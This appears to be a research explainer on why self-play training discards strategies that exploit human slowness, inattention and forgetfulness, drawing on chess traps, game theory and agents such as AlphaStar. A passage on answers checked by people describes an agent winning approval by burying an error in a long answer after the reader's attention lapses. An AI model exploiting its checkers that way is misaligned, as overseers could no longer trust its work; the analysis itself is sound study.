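# Strategies that exploit human limitations but never arise in self-play training

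## What counts as exploiting a human limit?

Self-play is a way of training programs, best known from chess, Go and video games, in which a program plays with or against current or earlier copies of itself. The copies have the same speed, attention and memory as the program, so it never meets an opponent as slow, distractible or forgetful as a person. It may later play against people, work with them or produce answers that they have to check. Some strategies succeed only because of a person's slowness, inattention or forgetfulness.

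The Stafford Gambit, a chess opening, contains a good example. Black gives up a pawn on the third move in return for quick development. On the sixth move White can bring a bishop to g5, which looks natural because it pins Black's knight against the queen, but it loses at once. Black captures a pawn with the pinned knight, leaving the queen undefended. If White takes the queen, Black gives checkmate two moves later, and if White takes the knight, White loses the queen. In *Stafford Gambit*, a guide to beating the opening, the grandmaster Grigoryan rates it as objectively the worst of the trick gambits and in practice the best. A prepared opponent reaches a winning position within a few moves, yet among players rated below about 1,500 (ordinary amateurs) Black may well come out ahead. Lichess' *Play the Stafford Gambit like Eric Rosen* counts 413 wins in 524 games for Rosen, who made the opening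 popular online. He is an International Master, so part of that record reflects his strength rather than the trap.

A chess engine finds White's correct replies almost immediately, but a person has to find them with the clock running. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, measured how much the clock matters in online games. Compared with the engine's best choice, players lost an average of 60 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) per move when they had more than half of their time left, and 136 when they had under 5% left. They blundered in 11.6% of the positions they faced with under 5% left. Dziwniel and Lu also built a human model, a program that predicts or imitates what people do. It blundered in 11.4% of these positions when given the real clock, close to the players' own rate, and in 9.0% when given a comfortable clock. By that estimate,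 haste accounts for roughly a fifth of the blunders, and the rest come from positions that people find hard even with time to think.

### Policies, equilibria and search

An agent is a program that acts, and its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose actions. In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) trained agents for a fighting game in which each player tries to knock the other off a stage. The policy took in the position, speed and current action of both fighters and chose among 54 controller inputs. The reward, which is the number that training is meant to increase, was plus one for each knockout the agent scored and minus one for each it suffered, with a small adjustment for damage. Training made an action more likely when it led to more reward than expected. In self-play, the network fought old versions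 of itself, and after two weeks it was beating ranked professionals.

Rock-paper-scissors is enough to introduce the terms from game theory. Score a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and suppose a player throws rock half the time and the other two shapes a quarter of the time each. The best response, the policy that scores highest against one given opponent, is to throw paper every time. It wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, an average of 0.25. Against a player who throws each shape a third of the time, every policy averages zero. Two such players are in equilibrium: neither gains by changing policy alone. Their average score, zero, is the value of the game. Exploitability is the amount a best response gains against a policy beyond that value. If *u*(*a*, *b*) is the average score of policy *a* against policy *b*, and *v* is the value of the game, then

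exploitability of *b* = max over *a* of *u*(*a*, *b*) − *v*.

The rock-heavy player has an exploitability of 0.25 and the even-handed player has none. Nobody can compute the best response exactly in games as large as chess, so researchers approximate it with victim-play, in which they train an adversary against a fixed copy of the target agent.

Many game programs combine a policy with search, which means looking ahead through possible moves before choosing one. Programmers measure search in nodes or visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines. With unlimited search, a program could work out the result of any chess position under perfect play by both sides. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, define a blunder as a move that makes this result worse for the player. They could apply the definition exactly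 because they studied only endings with at most six pieces, which computers have solved.

A search trap is a blunder that gives the opponent a fairly short forced win. According to *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012), such traps are common even in grandmaster games. People are vulnerable to them because they look ahead so little. In *CogniPlay*, Rautureau and Piette (2025) put the average depth for expert players at about five half-moves, where a half-move is one move by one side. In the Stafford Gambit, the checkmate comes on the sixth half-move, counting White's bishop move as the first.

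### How slow, inattentive and forgetful people are

A human limit is a bound on a person's reaction time, attention or memory. Reaction time is the easiest of these to measure. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) tested 1,469 adults, who pressed a button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after correction for delays in the monitor and mouse. Reaction time rose by about half a millisecond per year of age, and the standard deviation between people was only 27 milliseconds. Other large studies reported averages from 233 to almost 400 milliseconds, partly because slower equipment inflated them. All these figures are close to the minimum, since the participants knew what was coming and had only one response to make. A player who must recognise an attack and then choose a defence needs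 longer.

Attention is harder to measure. Its best-studied part is vigilance, which *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli. Research on it began in the Second World War, when British radar observers missed more and more submarines as their watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory with a clock hand that occasionally jumped two steps instead of one. Detection fell by about 10 percent after half an hour, according to the review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. In later experiments with many other tasks, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. Detection can also drop within three minutes, as it does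 in a task described in *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025), where viewers watch a stream of images and look for the few that stay on screen for 1,120 milliseconds instead of 800.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Klein and Feltmate (2025) weigh three possibilities in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research. Observers may get worse at telling a signal from the background, grow more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or stop attending for a while. Mackworth found that a break or feedback on performance reduced the decline, but that urging people to concentrate had no effect.

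Some skilled work shows no decline. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 experts as they read the mammograms of more than a million women. Cancer detection held steady over runs of up to 200 cases, and false alarms became rarer. These experts worked at their own pace and rested when they chose, whereas Mackworth's observers had to keep up with the clock. An opponent who controls the pace is therefore likely to exploit human inattention more effectively than one who lets the person set it.

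Working memory holds information in mind for immediate use. The best-known estimates of its capacity are George Miller's, of about seven items, and Nelson Cowan's, of about four chunks, where a chunk is a meaningful group such as the digits 911. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* reports that capacity depends on the material: around eight digits, close to six words, four or five colours, and one or two shaded cubes. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reports that recall settled at about three chunks when experimenters stopped people from silently rehearsing a list. Expertise helps by making the chunks bigger. Rautureau and Piette note that chess players remember pieces that attack or defend one another as a single unit.

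### Telling the cases apart

A limit-dependent strategy works only because the other party has a human limit. A general advantage is an ability that works against any opponent, human or not. Both produce wins against people, so a record of such wins cannot separate them. An evaluator can tell them apart by measuring how much the strategy improves on the agent's ordinary play, first against a person and then against the same person with the limit removed. A general advantage improves results in both matches, while a limit-dependent strategy improves them only in the first and has no effect or makes them worse in the second.

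In practice, the second opponent, a person without limits, is hard to find. An engine is a poor substitute because it also differs from a person in skill and knowledge. Giving a person more thinking time, written notes or a second reader comes closer, because each loosens one limit and leaves the rest of the person unchanged.

A person exploiting an agent's weakness is a different case. One player found that when they crouched at the edge of the stage, the network built by Firoiu and colleagues would not attack and eventually fell off the other side. The researchers hypothesised that the network had never encountered this behaviour because it had fought only old copies of itself. Self-play can also leave an agent without some strategies that would work against people, but a gap in its defence is not evidence that it has missed such a strategy.

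Exploitation in either direction requires no intent. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers trained agents against the opponent built into the game. One learning method, which estimates the future reward of each possible action, repeatedly produced an odd routine in which the agent walked to the edge of the stage, took one hit, and let the opponent's second attack miss and carry the opponent over the side. The method does not represent what the opponent believes or wants, and the agent kept using the routine because it ended in reward. Deliberate deception does require intent, because a deceiver acts in order to give someone a false belief. It also need not depend on a human limit, because even a tireless reader with a perfect memory will believe a lie that they have no way to check.

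### Four test cases

Superhuman speed in video games has to be judged tactic by tactic. The fighting-game agents responded within 33 milliseconds, a general advantage that would help against a slow program as much as against a slow person. But that speed can also support tactics that depend on human limits. For example, an attack might leave the attacker exposed for a tenth of a second. A person can't react in time to punish it, but a copy of the agent can, so the attack is useful only against the person.

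It is less clear whether making many threats at once exploits a human limit. Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025), in *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, treated each position as a network of pieces and squares linked by attack, defence and control, and computed a measure of tension that rises as the network gets denser. Tension stayed high for longer in 1,200 games between engines than in 1,200 games between grandmasters, although the grandmasters' games had the higher peak. Human players with more time on the clock also sustained more tension. The engines kept tension high against other engines, which it did not overload, and this suggests that the tension is a by-product of general skill rather than a way to overload people.

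The limit-dependent version is a move that an engine rates no higher than the alternatives but that a person finds harder to answer. Anderson and colleagues mention a mild form called speculative play, in which a player choosing between two moves that both draw under perfect play picks the one after which the opponent is more likely to go wrong. Their data indicate that this would work. They measure a position's danger by the share of legal moves that are blunders. Raising that share by 0.2 increased the blunder rate of online players more than a drop of 600 rating points did. Time mattered less than danger. In three-minute games, the blunder rate was nearly flat until about ten seconds remained, and players with 8 to 12 seconds left still blundered less than players with over a minute who faced positions where the share of blunders was 0.2 higher. Such positions would be useful to an engine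 that gives odds by starting without one of its pieces.

The third case, a long answer with an error buried in it, comes from outside games. Suppose an agent is rewarded when a person reads its answer and approves it. Length is a general advantage if long answers win approval by being more complete, but the strategy is limit-dependent if they win because the reader's attention has lapsed by the time the error appears, or because two contradictory statements are too far apart for the reader to hold in mind together. A reader who checked every line would reject the same answer. An accidental mistake becomes a strategy only when training rewards the pattern, whether or not anything in the agent represents the reader's fatigue. The strength of the effect is uncertain, because the vigilance experiments used clock hands and flashing images rather than long answers, and the results from mammogram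 readers suggest that experts working at their own pace may continue to perform well.

The Stafford Gambit is the fourth case, a trick that works only once on each person. It passes the test for limit dependence, since a White player who could calculate far enough would never fall for it. Grigoryan reduces the remedy to a handful of moves that anyone can memorise. A White player who has learned them no longer needs to calculate, and the gambit just leaves Black a pawn down. By contrast, no amount of study can bring a person's reaction time down to 33 milliseconds. A trick that works only once on each person can still keep benefiting an agent that constantly meets new people.

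An overseer is whoever decides what an agent is rewarded for or allowed to do. If an agent is trained against copies of itself, or under a strong AI overseer, does the training miss strategies that depend on human limits? If it does, can the agent still find them later, once it deals with people?

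## Why does training against copies discard strategies that would work on people?

The usual argument is that self-play rewards an agent only for doing well against its copy, so training strengthens a habit only if it helps against the copy. The copy doesn't have human limits, so a strategy that exploits those limits at best gains nothing. Usually it lowers the agent's reward, because a move that sets a trap is seldom the best move against an opponent who sees the trap. Training therefore makes the strategy rarer until the agent hardly ever plays it.

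None of this would matter if whatever did best against copies also did best against everyone else. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game transitive if every policy *v* has a rating *f*(*v*) and the score between two policies is the difference between their ratings:

φ(*v*, *w*) = *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*).

In a transitive game, a single rating determines how a policy fares against every opponent, so the same policy is best whichever opponent the agent trains against. Limit-dependent strategies cannot exist in such a game, because they would have to raise the agent's score against a person without raising it against a copy. But few games are purely transitive. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that a symmetric two-player zero-sum game (one in which each player's gain is the other's loss) is in general the sum of a transitive part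 and a cyclic part, in which wins against some opponents offset losses to others. Limit-dependent strategies belong to the cyclic part.

### A trap in numbers

Suppose that ordinary play scores zero on average, and that a trap costs 0.1 when the opponent refutes it and gains 0.9 when the opponent overlooks it. If *q* is the chance of overlooking it, the trap is worth

0.9*q* − 0.1(1 − *q*) = *q* − 0.1.

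A copy that never overlooks the trap has *q* = 0, so the trap loses 0.1 every time and training drops it. Against a person with *q* = 0.3, the same trap gains 0.2 on average. It breaks even when the opponent misses it one time in ten. In general, a trap that loses *c* when spotted and gains *g* when missed comes out ahead on average if *q* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *g*), so a trap with a small enough loss can work even on people who rarely miss it. If the loss were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the trap would come out ahead against anyone who missed it more than about once in ninety times.

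When two moves both lead to a draw under perfect play, an agent can play speculatively by choosing the one that is harder for a person to answer. A perfect copy holds the draw after either move, so self-play neither encourages nor discourages that choice. How often the agent makes it depends on how training started and on noise.

The speed of learning depends on how often the agent already plays the trap. A softmax policy assigns each action a number, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the gradient, meaning the rate at which expected reward changes as a logit changes. It equals the action's probability multiplied by the difference between that action's reward and the policy's average reward. If the agent plays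 the trap with probability *p* and otherwise plays normally, its average reward is *p*(*q* − 0.1), and the gradient for the trap is

*p*[(*q* − 0.1) − *p*(*q* − 0.1)] = *p*(1 − *p*)(*q* − 0.1).

The last factor determines the direction of learning, so *p* falls against the copy and rises against the person. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) scales the speed. It is 0.25 when *p* = 0.5 and about 0.001 when *p* = 0.001, so an agent that has almost abandoned the trap learns about 250 times more slowly than one that plays it half the time.

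The same factor slows the removal of the trap. With exact gradients and small, equal steps, the agent needs half as many updates to recover the trap against people as it took to remove it in self-play, because the stake is 0.2 against people and 0.1 in self-play. Recovery is therefore quick in principle, but a program can play itself millions of times, and people cannot supply games at anything like that rate.

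Real agents also have to estimate the gradient from the games they play. At *p* = 0.001, the agent tries the trap once in a thousand opportunities, and the person refutes it seven times out of ten. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) traces the problem to agents that gather experience with the same policy they are updating. A near-deterministic policy rarely produces the samples that would change it, even if it plays badly. The remedy is to gather experience with a separate policy that tries every action often enough. A policy that set the trap 5% of the time would produce fifty times as many trials.

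A third action can make the return even slower. Mei and colleagues simulated a choice between actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the agent started with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, it was close to the best policy after 100 updates. With the first two probabilities swapped, it drifted toward the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 updates to get away. Mei and Osband (2026) explain in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* that the bad action lowers the average, which makes the second-best action look better than average. Since the agent plays the second-best action nearly all the time, that action's logit can grow faster than the logit of the best action, which the agent rarely plays. A trap that would do slightly better against people than good ordinary play is like the best action in this example.

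Mei and Osband also propose a remedy, a learning rule that gives little weight to actions that are both rare and harmful. Near a suboptimal policy, this rule stops bad actions from reinforcing the action the agent currently favours. But it helps little in the two-action trap, where the best action is still rare and there is no bad third action to discount.

### What the minimax theorem guarantees

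John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, where *u*(*x*, *y*) is the first player's average score and both players may randomise,

max over *x* of min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = *v*.

The left side is the most that the first player can guarantee against an opponent who always finds the best reply. The right side is the lowest payoff to which the second player can limit the first. Because the two are equal, each player has a policy that secures its share whatever the other does. In a balanced game the value *v* is zero. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that an equilibrium player therefore does not lose in expectation against anyone. A program that reaches equilibrium by self-play thus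 needs no knowledge of people to at least break even against them on average.

The theorem guarantees the agent a minimum score, but not the highest possible score against a weak opponent. In the example, ordinary play has an exploitability of zero and always setting the trap has an exploitability of 0.1, so an equilibrium agent does not set the trap. This holds even if everyone it will meet overlooks the trap three times in ten, in which case the agent gives up 0.2 per game. Balduzzi and colleagues treat guaranteeing a tie and exploiting an opponent as separate aims, and argue that an agent needs a varied population of strategies to do both.

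Exploitation is risky because some opponents will know the refutation. If a share *s* of people know it and the rest overlook the trap three times in ten, then the average chance *q* that an opponent overlooks it is 0.3(1 − *s*), and the trap is worth setting as long as fewer than two-thirds of people know the refutation. An agent that cannot tell who knows it has to weigh the average gain against the loss to an opponent who does. Self-play training settles this choice in advance because it treats every opponent as knowing the refutation.

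Equilibrium agents can still beat people heavily, because people make mistakes without being tricked into them and the agent benefits from those mistakes. Traps therefore add almost nothing for an agent that already wins 99 games in 100 by ordinary play. They can add a good deal for an agent that starts a piece down or keeps reaching drawn positions.

Game programmers saw the limits of assuming perfect replies long before modern self-play. Reibman and Ballard (1983), in *Non-Minimax Search Strategies for Use Against Fallible Opponents*, replaced the usual search rule, which assumes that the opponent always finds the best move, with one that uses a model of imperfect play. In some situations, this improved play at least as much as searching one half-move deeper. Play improved against perfect opponents as well as imperfect ones, so at least part of the gain did not depend on the opponent's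 mistakes.

### Cooperation and games with more players

In games that involve cooperation, self-play no longer guarantees even a minimum result when playing with people. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that infinite computing power would not restore that guarantee, because there may be endless workable conventions for cooperating and people use only a few of them. In their example, agents that learned to communicate from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English.

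In a two-player zero-sum game, the players can use policies from different equilibria and the score will still be *v*. Cooperative games lack this property. Suppose two partners each choose signal A or signal B, and both score 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. An agent that learned to choose A by training with its copy will score 0 with a person who chooses B.

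In cooperative tasks, self-play also discards strategies that would help people. Suppose that reminding a partner about a task lowers the team's score by 0.1, and that a forgotten task lowers it by 1. If the partner forgets with probability *q*, and a reminder always works, the reminder is worth *q* − 0.1, the same as the trap. When the partner is a copy that never forgets, reminders only lower the score, so training removes them. The agent then does worse with a forgetful person than it could have. The absence of limit-dependent strategies is therefore not evidence that an agent suits people well.

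With three or more players, the guarantee can fail even when the agent and the others don't cooperate. An equilibrium does not protect a player when two others change policy at once, whether they collude or just play differently from the copies. Bakhtin and colleagues mention a seven-player Diplomacy agent that did very well among its own copies and poorly with other players. They note that self-play has nevertheless succeeded in six-player poker, which is highly adversarial and so depends little on convention.

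### Copies that are weak, limited or careless

The argument assumes that *q* is zero for the copy, which is false at the start of training because an untrained copy overlooks nearly everything. Traps can therefore spread early and disappear once the copies learn to answer them. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the company's first account of its StarCraft II agent, describes this pattern. Early in training the agents favoured risky "cheesy" strategies, such as very quick rushes with gun towers or with units that the enemy cannot see without a detector, but they discarded these as training went on. An early copy may fall for such a rush because it has not yet learned the defence, while an unprepared person may know the defence but be too slow or too distracted to use it.

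Many training schemes keep old versions in the pool of opponents, which could preserve a trap. If 30% of the pool consists of early versions that miss the trap half the time, the average *q* is 0.15 and the trap appears worthwhile. But this overstates the trap's value, because it attributes the full 0.9 to the trap even against opponents that ordinary play would beat anyway. Balduzzi and colleagues describe a related problem for learning in general. Under the Elo rating model, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, the gradient nearly vanishes against a much weaker opponent. An opponent that the agent already beats 99% of the time provides about a twenty-fifth of the learning signal of an equal one. Old versions are therefore most likely to preserve a trap when they are strong enough to keep games close but still miss the trap.

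Copies can also share a human limit if the designers build it in. In its matches against professionals, the first version of AlphaStar took an average of 350 milliseconds to respond to what it observed. DeepMind then built a version that had to move a camera around the map, as people do, and could see and act only within the camera's view. The version in DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* report (2019) was also limited to 22 actions per five seconds. Under such rules, an attack in two places at once can overload a copy too, because it has to choose where to look, so self-play could discover and reward the tactic. One of the professionals, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, said after losing to AlphaStar that his own play relies on "forcing mistakes and being able to exploit human reactions".

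Self-play can find a strategy that exploits a shared limit even if the limit is less severe for the agent than for people. If the camera makes a copy miss a trap 15% of the time and a person misses it 30% of the time, the trap earns 0.05 in training and 0.2 against the person, so self-play finds it, but with a weaker signal. If the copy misses it only 5% of the time, self-play drops it. Designers impose limits on speed and viewing because these are easy to specify and make a match fair. An agent with only those limits still does not tire or lose concentration, so they would not help self-play find strategies that depend on fatigue.

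Exploration, which means trying actions that currently look inferior, makes the agent set the trap more often and also makes the copy blunder.

The first effect is easy to calculate for an entropy bonus, a common addition to the reward that penalises near-deterministic policies. With a bonus of strength τ, the best softmax policy plays each action with probability proportional to *e* raised to its reward divided by τ. For τ = 0.05, an agent facing a copy that always refutes the trap would still set it 12% of the time, so it could still catch an opponent who overlooks the trap. At τ = 0.01, the figure falls to about one time in 22,000. Designers often reduce the bonus as training proceeds, so the agent would end up almost never setting the trap.

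The second effect depends on the kind of exploration. With an entropy bonus of 0.05, a copy that has two possible replies to the trap would choose the wrong one only about twice in a billion times, because that reply loses a full point. Purely random moves are made regardless of how much they lose. If a copy plays a random legal move 5% of the time, in a position where 80% of the legal moves lose, it will go wrong 4% of the time. That is too rare to reward a trap that gives up 0.1 points, but often enough to reward one that gives up 0.02.

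Training against a copy that errs at random therefore rewards reaching positions with few safe replies. Anderson and colleagues found that the share of blunders among the legal moves strongly predicts whether people blunder, so a careless copy could teach an agent to seek positions that are hard for people. The overlap is only partial, because a random mover is as likely to miss an obvious recapture as a deep defence, while people mainly miss the deep defence. Epstein's *Toward an Ideal Trainer* found that random variety did not reliably prepare a game-learning program, and that a program directing its own training may overlook important situations.

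### Training that never settles

The argument also assumes that training runs long enough, and steadily enough, to reach an equilibrium. In the simplest form of self-play, each new policy is a best response to the opponent's last one. If the policies stop changing, they are in equilibrium, because each is a best response to the other. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) shows that they may never stop changing, even in games where both players see everything. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) holds that self-play provably converges in such games, but that cannot be true of every learning rule. Both works say that self-play can fail to converge when players have hidden information, and the resulting policies may be easy to exploit.

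Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, measured how exploitable policies trained by simple self-play are. In matching pennies, where two players each choose heads or tails, self-play circled the equilibrium, and the final policies were almost maximally exploitable. Savcı then trained neural networks on four board games and tested each by victim-play, which trains an adversary to beat it. The adversary won 79% of its games in Connect Four and 94% in Othello, but only 25% in Animal Shogi, a small relative of chess in which self-play improved steadily. Pulling the policy toward a running average of its past versions cut the adversary's win rates in Connect Four and Othello to 43% and 55%. In Hex, on an 11-by-11 board, every method stayed around 90% exploitable even after ten times as much training.

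These were short training runs without search, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest programs. Later attacks on Go engines showed that far larger self-play runs have not reached equilibrium either.

If training doesn't converge, a discarded trap can return. DeepMind calls the underlying problem forgetting, in which an agent that keeps improving against its latest copy may lose the ability to beat an older version. Suppose the agent sets the trap once in a thousand games. Its copies then get little practice at refuting it, and changes elsewhere in the network may erode the defence. Once they overlook the trap more than one time in ten, setting it improves the agent's results again. The trap becomes more common, the copies relearn the refutation, and the cycle restarts. Whether the finished agent sets the trap then depends on when training happened to stop. The traps that return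 this way are those whose refutation a network forgets, and nobody has shown that people tend to miss the same ones.

An agent can also discard a trap because it hasn't practised it. DeepMind notes that some valid strategies look less and less effective because the agent has abandoned them in favour of one that was easier to improve. The example assumed that the agent can always collect its 0.9 when the opponent goes wrong. If exploiting the trap takes twenty accurate moves, an agent that has never practised them would score far less, and it might reject the trap even against people.

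The amount of cycling depends on the level of play. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, compare a game's strategies to a spinning top, with skill as its height and the number of cycles as its width. The shape is wide at middling skill, where many styles beat one another in circles, and narrows toward the strongest play. They found this shape in nine games.

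Their case includes a proof that very long cycles exist. If each player can communicate *n* bits of information through early moves before the result is decided, strategies can use those moves to identify each other and then win or lose according to any table of results the designer chooses. This allows a cycle of about 2ⁿ strategies, and in Go, *n* is at least 1,000. Nobody would play most of these strategies, so the proof shows how long cycles can be, but not how often training falls into them.

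If the picture is right, traps should appear and disappear mainly in the middle of training and become rarer as the agent nears the top level of play. Most people play in the wide middle range of skill, where many strategies beat one style and lose to another. A strong self-play agent has moved beyond that range, and its training hasn't required it to retain which strategies beat which kinds of player.

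DeepMind tried to counter forgetting with the League, a population that contains main agents, which try to beat everyone, and exploiter agents, which try only to expose the main agents' flaws. Exploiters make the pool more varied, but they look for flaws in AlphaStar, so they don't discover traps that work only on people.

The human games in AlphaStar's training are a more likely source. The agents began by imitating replays of human matches, and DeepMind kept steering them toward human strategies throughout self-play. If professionals win by exploiting one another's reactions, those tactics are in the replays, and an agent can copy them before they earn it any reward. Suppose people set the example trap 10% of the time, and training penalises departures from human play with a weight of 0.05, the same as the entropy bonus. The agent would then keep setting the trap about 1.5% of the time,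 even though every copy refutes it.

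## Does self-play still produce agents that win by being faster than people?

Self-play still produces agents that win by being faster than people, because speed also helps against a copy of the agent. An agent that dodges an attack in time scores better whether the attacker is a program or a person, so self-play rewards dodging. The agent is fast even before training because it reads the state of the game directly and computes a reply within milliseconds. Training only teaches it how to use that speed. It can therefore beat people by being faster without having learned anything about how slow they are.

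### Agents at full speed

The fighting-game agents that Firoiu and colleagues trained reacted in 33 milliseconds, while people take more than 200. One of these networks outscored each of the ten ranked professionals it played, with 65 knockouts to their 36 overall.

The network always played Captain Falcon, a character whose attacks take about 250 milliseconds to become dangerous. A person who sees such an attack begin has almost no time left to respond, but a copy of the network has more than 200 milliseconds to spare. Copies in self-play therefore avoid these attacks more easily than people do, so the agent may have used them too rarely against professionals. The researchers later trained six networks, each playing a different character, against one another. These networks did not have the earlier agent's strange weakness against an opponent crouching at the edge of the stage, but all six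 were equally fast, so they still had no experience of slow opponents.

DeepMind's AlphaStar caused a public argument about speed. It plays StarCraft II, a game in which players build bases and command armies in real time. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, Komincz and Dario "TLO" Wünsch, 5–0 each, although Wünsch was not playing the race (one of three factions) that he plays professionally. On the day DeepMind announced the results in January 2019, Komincz won a live game against a version limited to a camera view, whereas the earlier version saw everything visible to its units at once.

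DeepMind had pointed to AlphaStar's modest average speed. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, checked the recordings. In the second game against Komincz, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute to his 270, and its busiest five seconds were also slower than his, at 495 actions per minute against 615. But Komincz peaked early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, which achieved little, while AlphaStar peaked in battle, where every command counted. In 15 recordings of other professional games, players' peaks in combat were mostly between 200 and 350, and Korzekwa doubted that anyone had exceeded 450 without adding needless actions. AlphaStar averaged more than 500 for over five seconds on six occasions, with perfect accuracy.

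Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar had probably won through speed, but found this hard to prove, partly because someone has to judge by eye which actions belong to a battle. Even if that is right, the speed would have helped against any opponent, because an army fights better when each soldier receives separate orders. AlphaStar learned that control by playing copies of itself that had it too.

### Slowing the agent down

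A simple way to measure how much speed contributes to an agent's wins is to slow the agent down and see how often it still wins. DeepMind did this with agents that played capture the flag in Quake III Arena, a first-person shooter. Each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base, and a player who is tagged by an opponent returns to their own base. Thirty agents learned from the screen image by playing with and against one another.

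*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki et al., 2018) reports that its agents responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people. The agents' tagging accuracy was 80%, against 48% for people, although people were much better at long range. When the researchers cut the agents' accuracy to the human level without retraining them, the agents won less often but still more often than people did. Two professional game testers practised for twelve hours against one pair of full-speed agents and won only a quarter of their games.

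Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) trained *Capture the Flag* agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players won 21% of games against them, and testers looking for weaknesses won 30%. The agents tagged opponents about as often as people did, but they picked up, captured and recovered more flags. Most of their advantage therefore came from factors such as where they went and how they worked together, rather than from quick reactions.

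Delay hurt performance far more in the fighting game. In 2017, Firoiu and colleagues gave a delayed network the most recent frames along with the actions it had taken on them. The agents remained fairly strong with a delay of two or four frames, but performance fell sharply at around six to ten. The researchers suspected that the handicap itself was only part of the cause, because delay also puts more time between an action and its reward, which makes it harder to learn which action earned the reward. A drop in strength under delay can therefore make an agent seem more reliant on speed than it was.

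Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018), in *At Human Speed*, found a way to recover much of the lost strength. They put the agent's actions in a queue, so that an action chosen at step *t* took effect *d* steps later. By then the agent's character might be jumping or stunned, and the chosen action might be useless. So they trained a second network, *P*, to predict the next state of the game from the current state and an action. Starting from the current state *s*₀ = *s*ₜ, the agent runs *P* through all the actions still in the queue:

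*s*ᵢ₊₁ = *P*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ₜ₋d₊ᵢ), for *i* = 0, …, *d* − 1.

The result is an estimate of the state in which the new action will take effect, and the policy chooses an action for that state. The idea comes from human perception, which also seems to anticipate where a moving object will be.

The agents played Professor Pro, the top player in the United Kingdom, who was ranked 41st in the world. With a reaction time of about 210 milliseconds, the agent without prediction lost all six games, and the agent with prediction won three of eight. At about 240 milliseconds, an agent with prediction won two of seven. Agents with prediction could therefore challenge a professional at human-like reaction times, though they lost more games than they won.

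The delay also gave every copy roughly human reaction times, so self-play could now reward tactics that exploit slow reactions, as it could with AlphaStar's camera. Nobody knows whether these agents learned such tactics, because a close record against one professional was possible either way.

### Training under human-like limits

After the January matches, DeepMind tightened AlphaStar's limits. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe two delays in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, in addition to the camera and the cap of 22 actions per five seconds. With each action, the agent chose when to look at the game again, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be late to notice something unexpected. In live games, another 110 milliseconds passed between an observation and the resulting action. This second delay was absent from training, so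 the copies in training reacted slightly faster than the agent that people played against.

AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's public ladder and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races, placing it above 99.8% of ranked players. Depending on the race, it averaged 200 to 259 actions per minute, while people averaged 234 to 317, and its peaks were well below theirs. Wünsch, a co-author of the paper who advised DeepMind on the limits, judged its control excellent but within what a person could theoretically achieve. He also exploited its limited attention, noticing that it sometimes missed things when he did several at once.

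AlphaStar's league trained twelve agents at the same time. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter that targeted the main agents, and two league exploiters that looked for strategies no player in the pool could counter. Saved copies joined the pool during training, bringing the total to almost 900 players after 44 days.

A main agent spent 35% of its games on ordinary self-play and 50% on past players, with the hardest ones appearing most often. If the agent beats an opponent with probability *x*, its chance of meeting that opponent is proportional to

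(1 − *x*)^*p*,

where *p* sets how strongly the schedule favours hard opponents. With *p* = 2, an opponent that wins half its games against the agent appears 25 times as often as one that wins a tenth. The remaining 15% of games went to old main agents that the current one could no longer beat and to past main exploiters, or to more self-play if there were none. From time to time, training reset the exploiters to the network that imitated human games, so that they would search in new directions.

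The league produced many specialised strategies. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only around 200 among main agents alone. The main agents seem to have learned to counter most of the exploiters' strategies. Since the league contained only programs, none of these strategies could have depended on an opponent's fatigue.

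Vinyals and colleagues also tested how the action limit affected learning by training agents with limits from zero to twice the standard one, and one agent with no limit. Lowering the limit made the agents much weaker, as expected, but raising it weakened them too. They suggest that an agent allowed more actions may spend its effort refining micro-tactics, the fine control of units in battle, instead of learning varied strategies. If so, extra speed can lead agents in self-play to learn less strategy, because better unit control quickly improves their results against copies of themselves.

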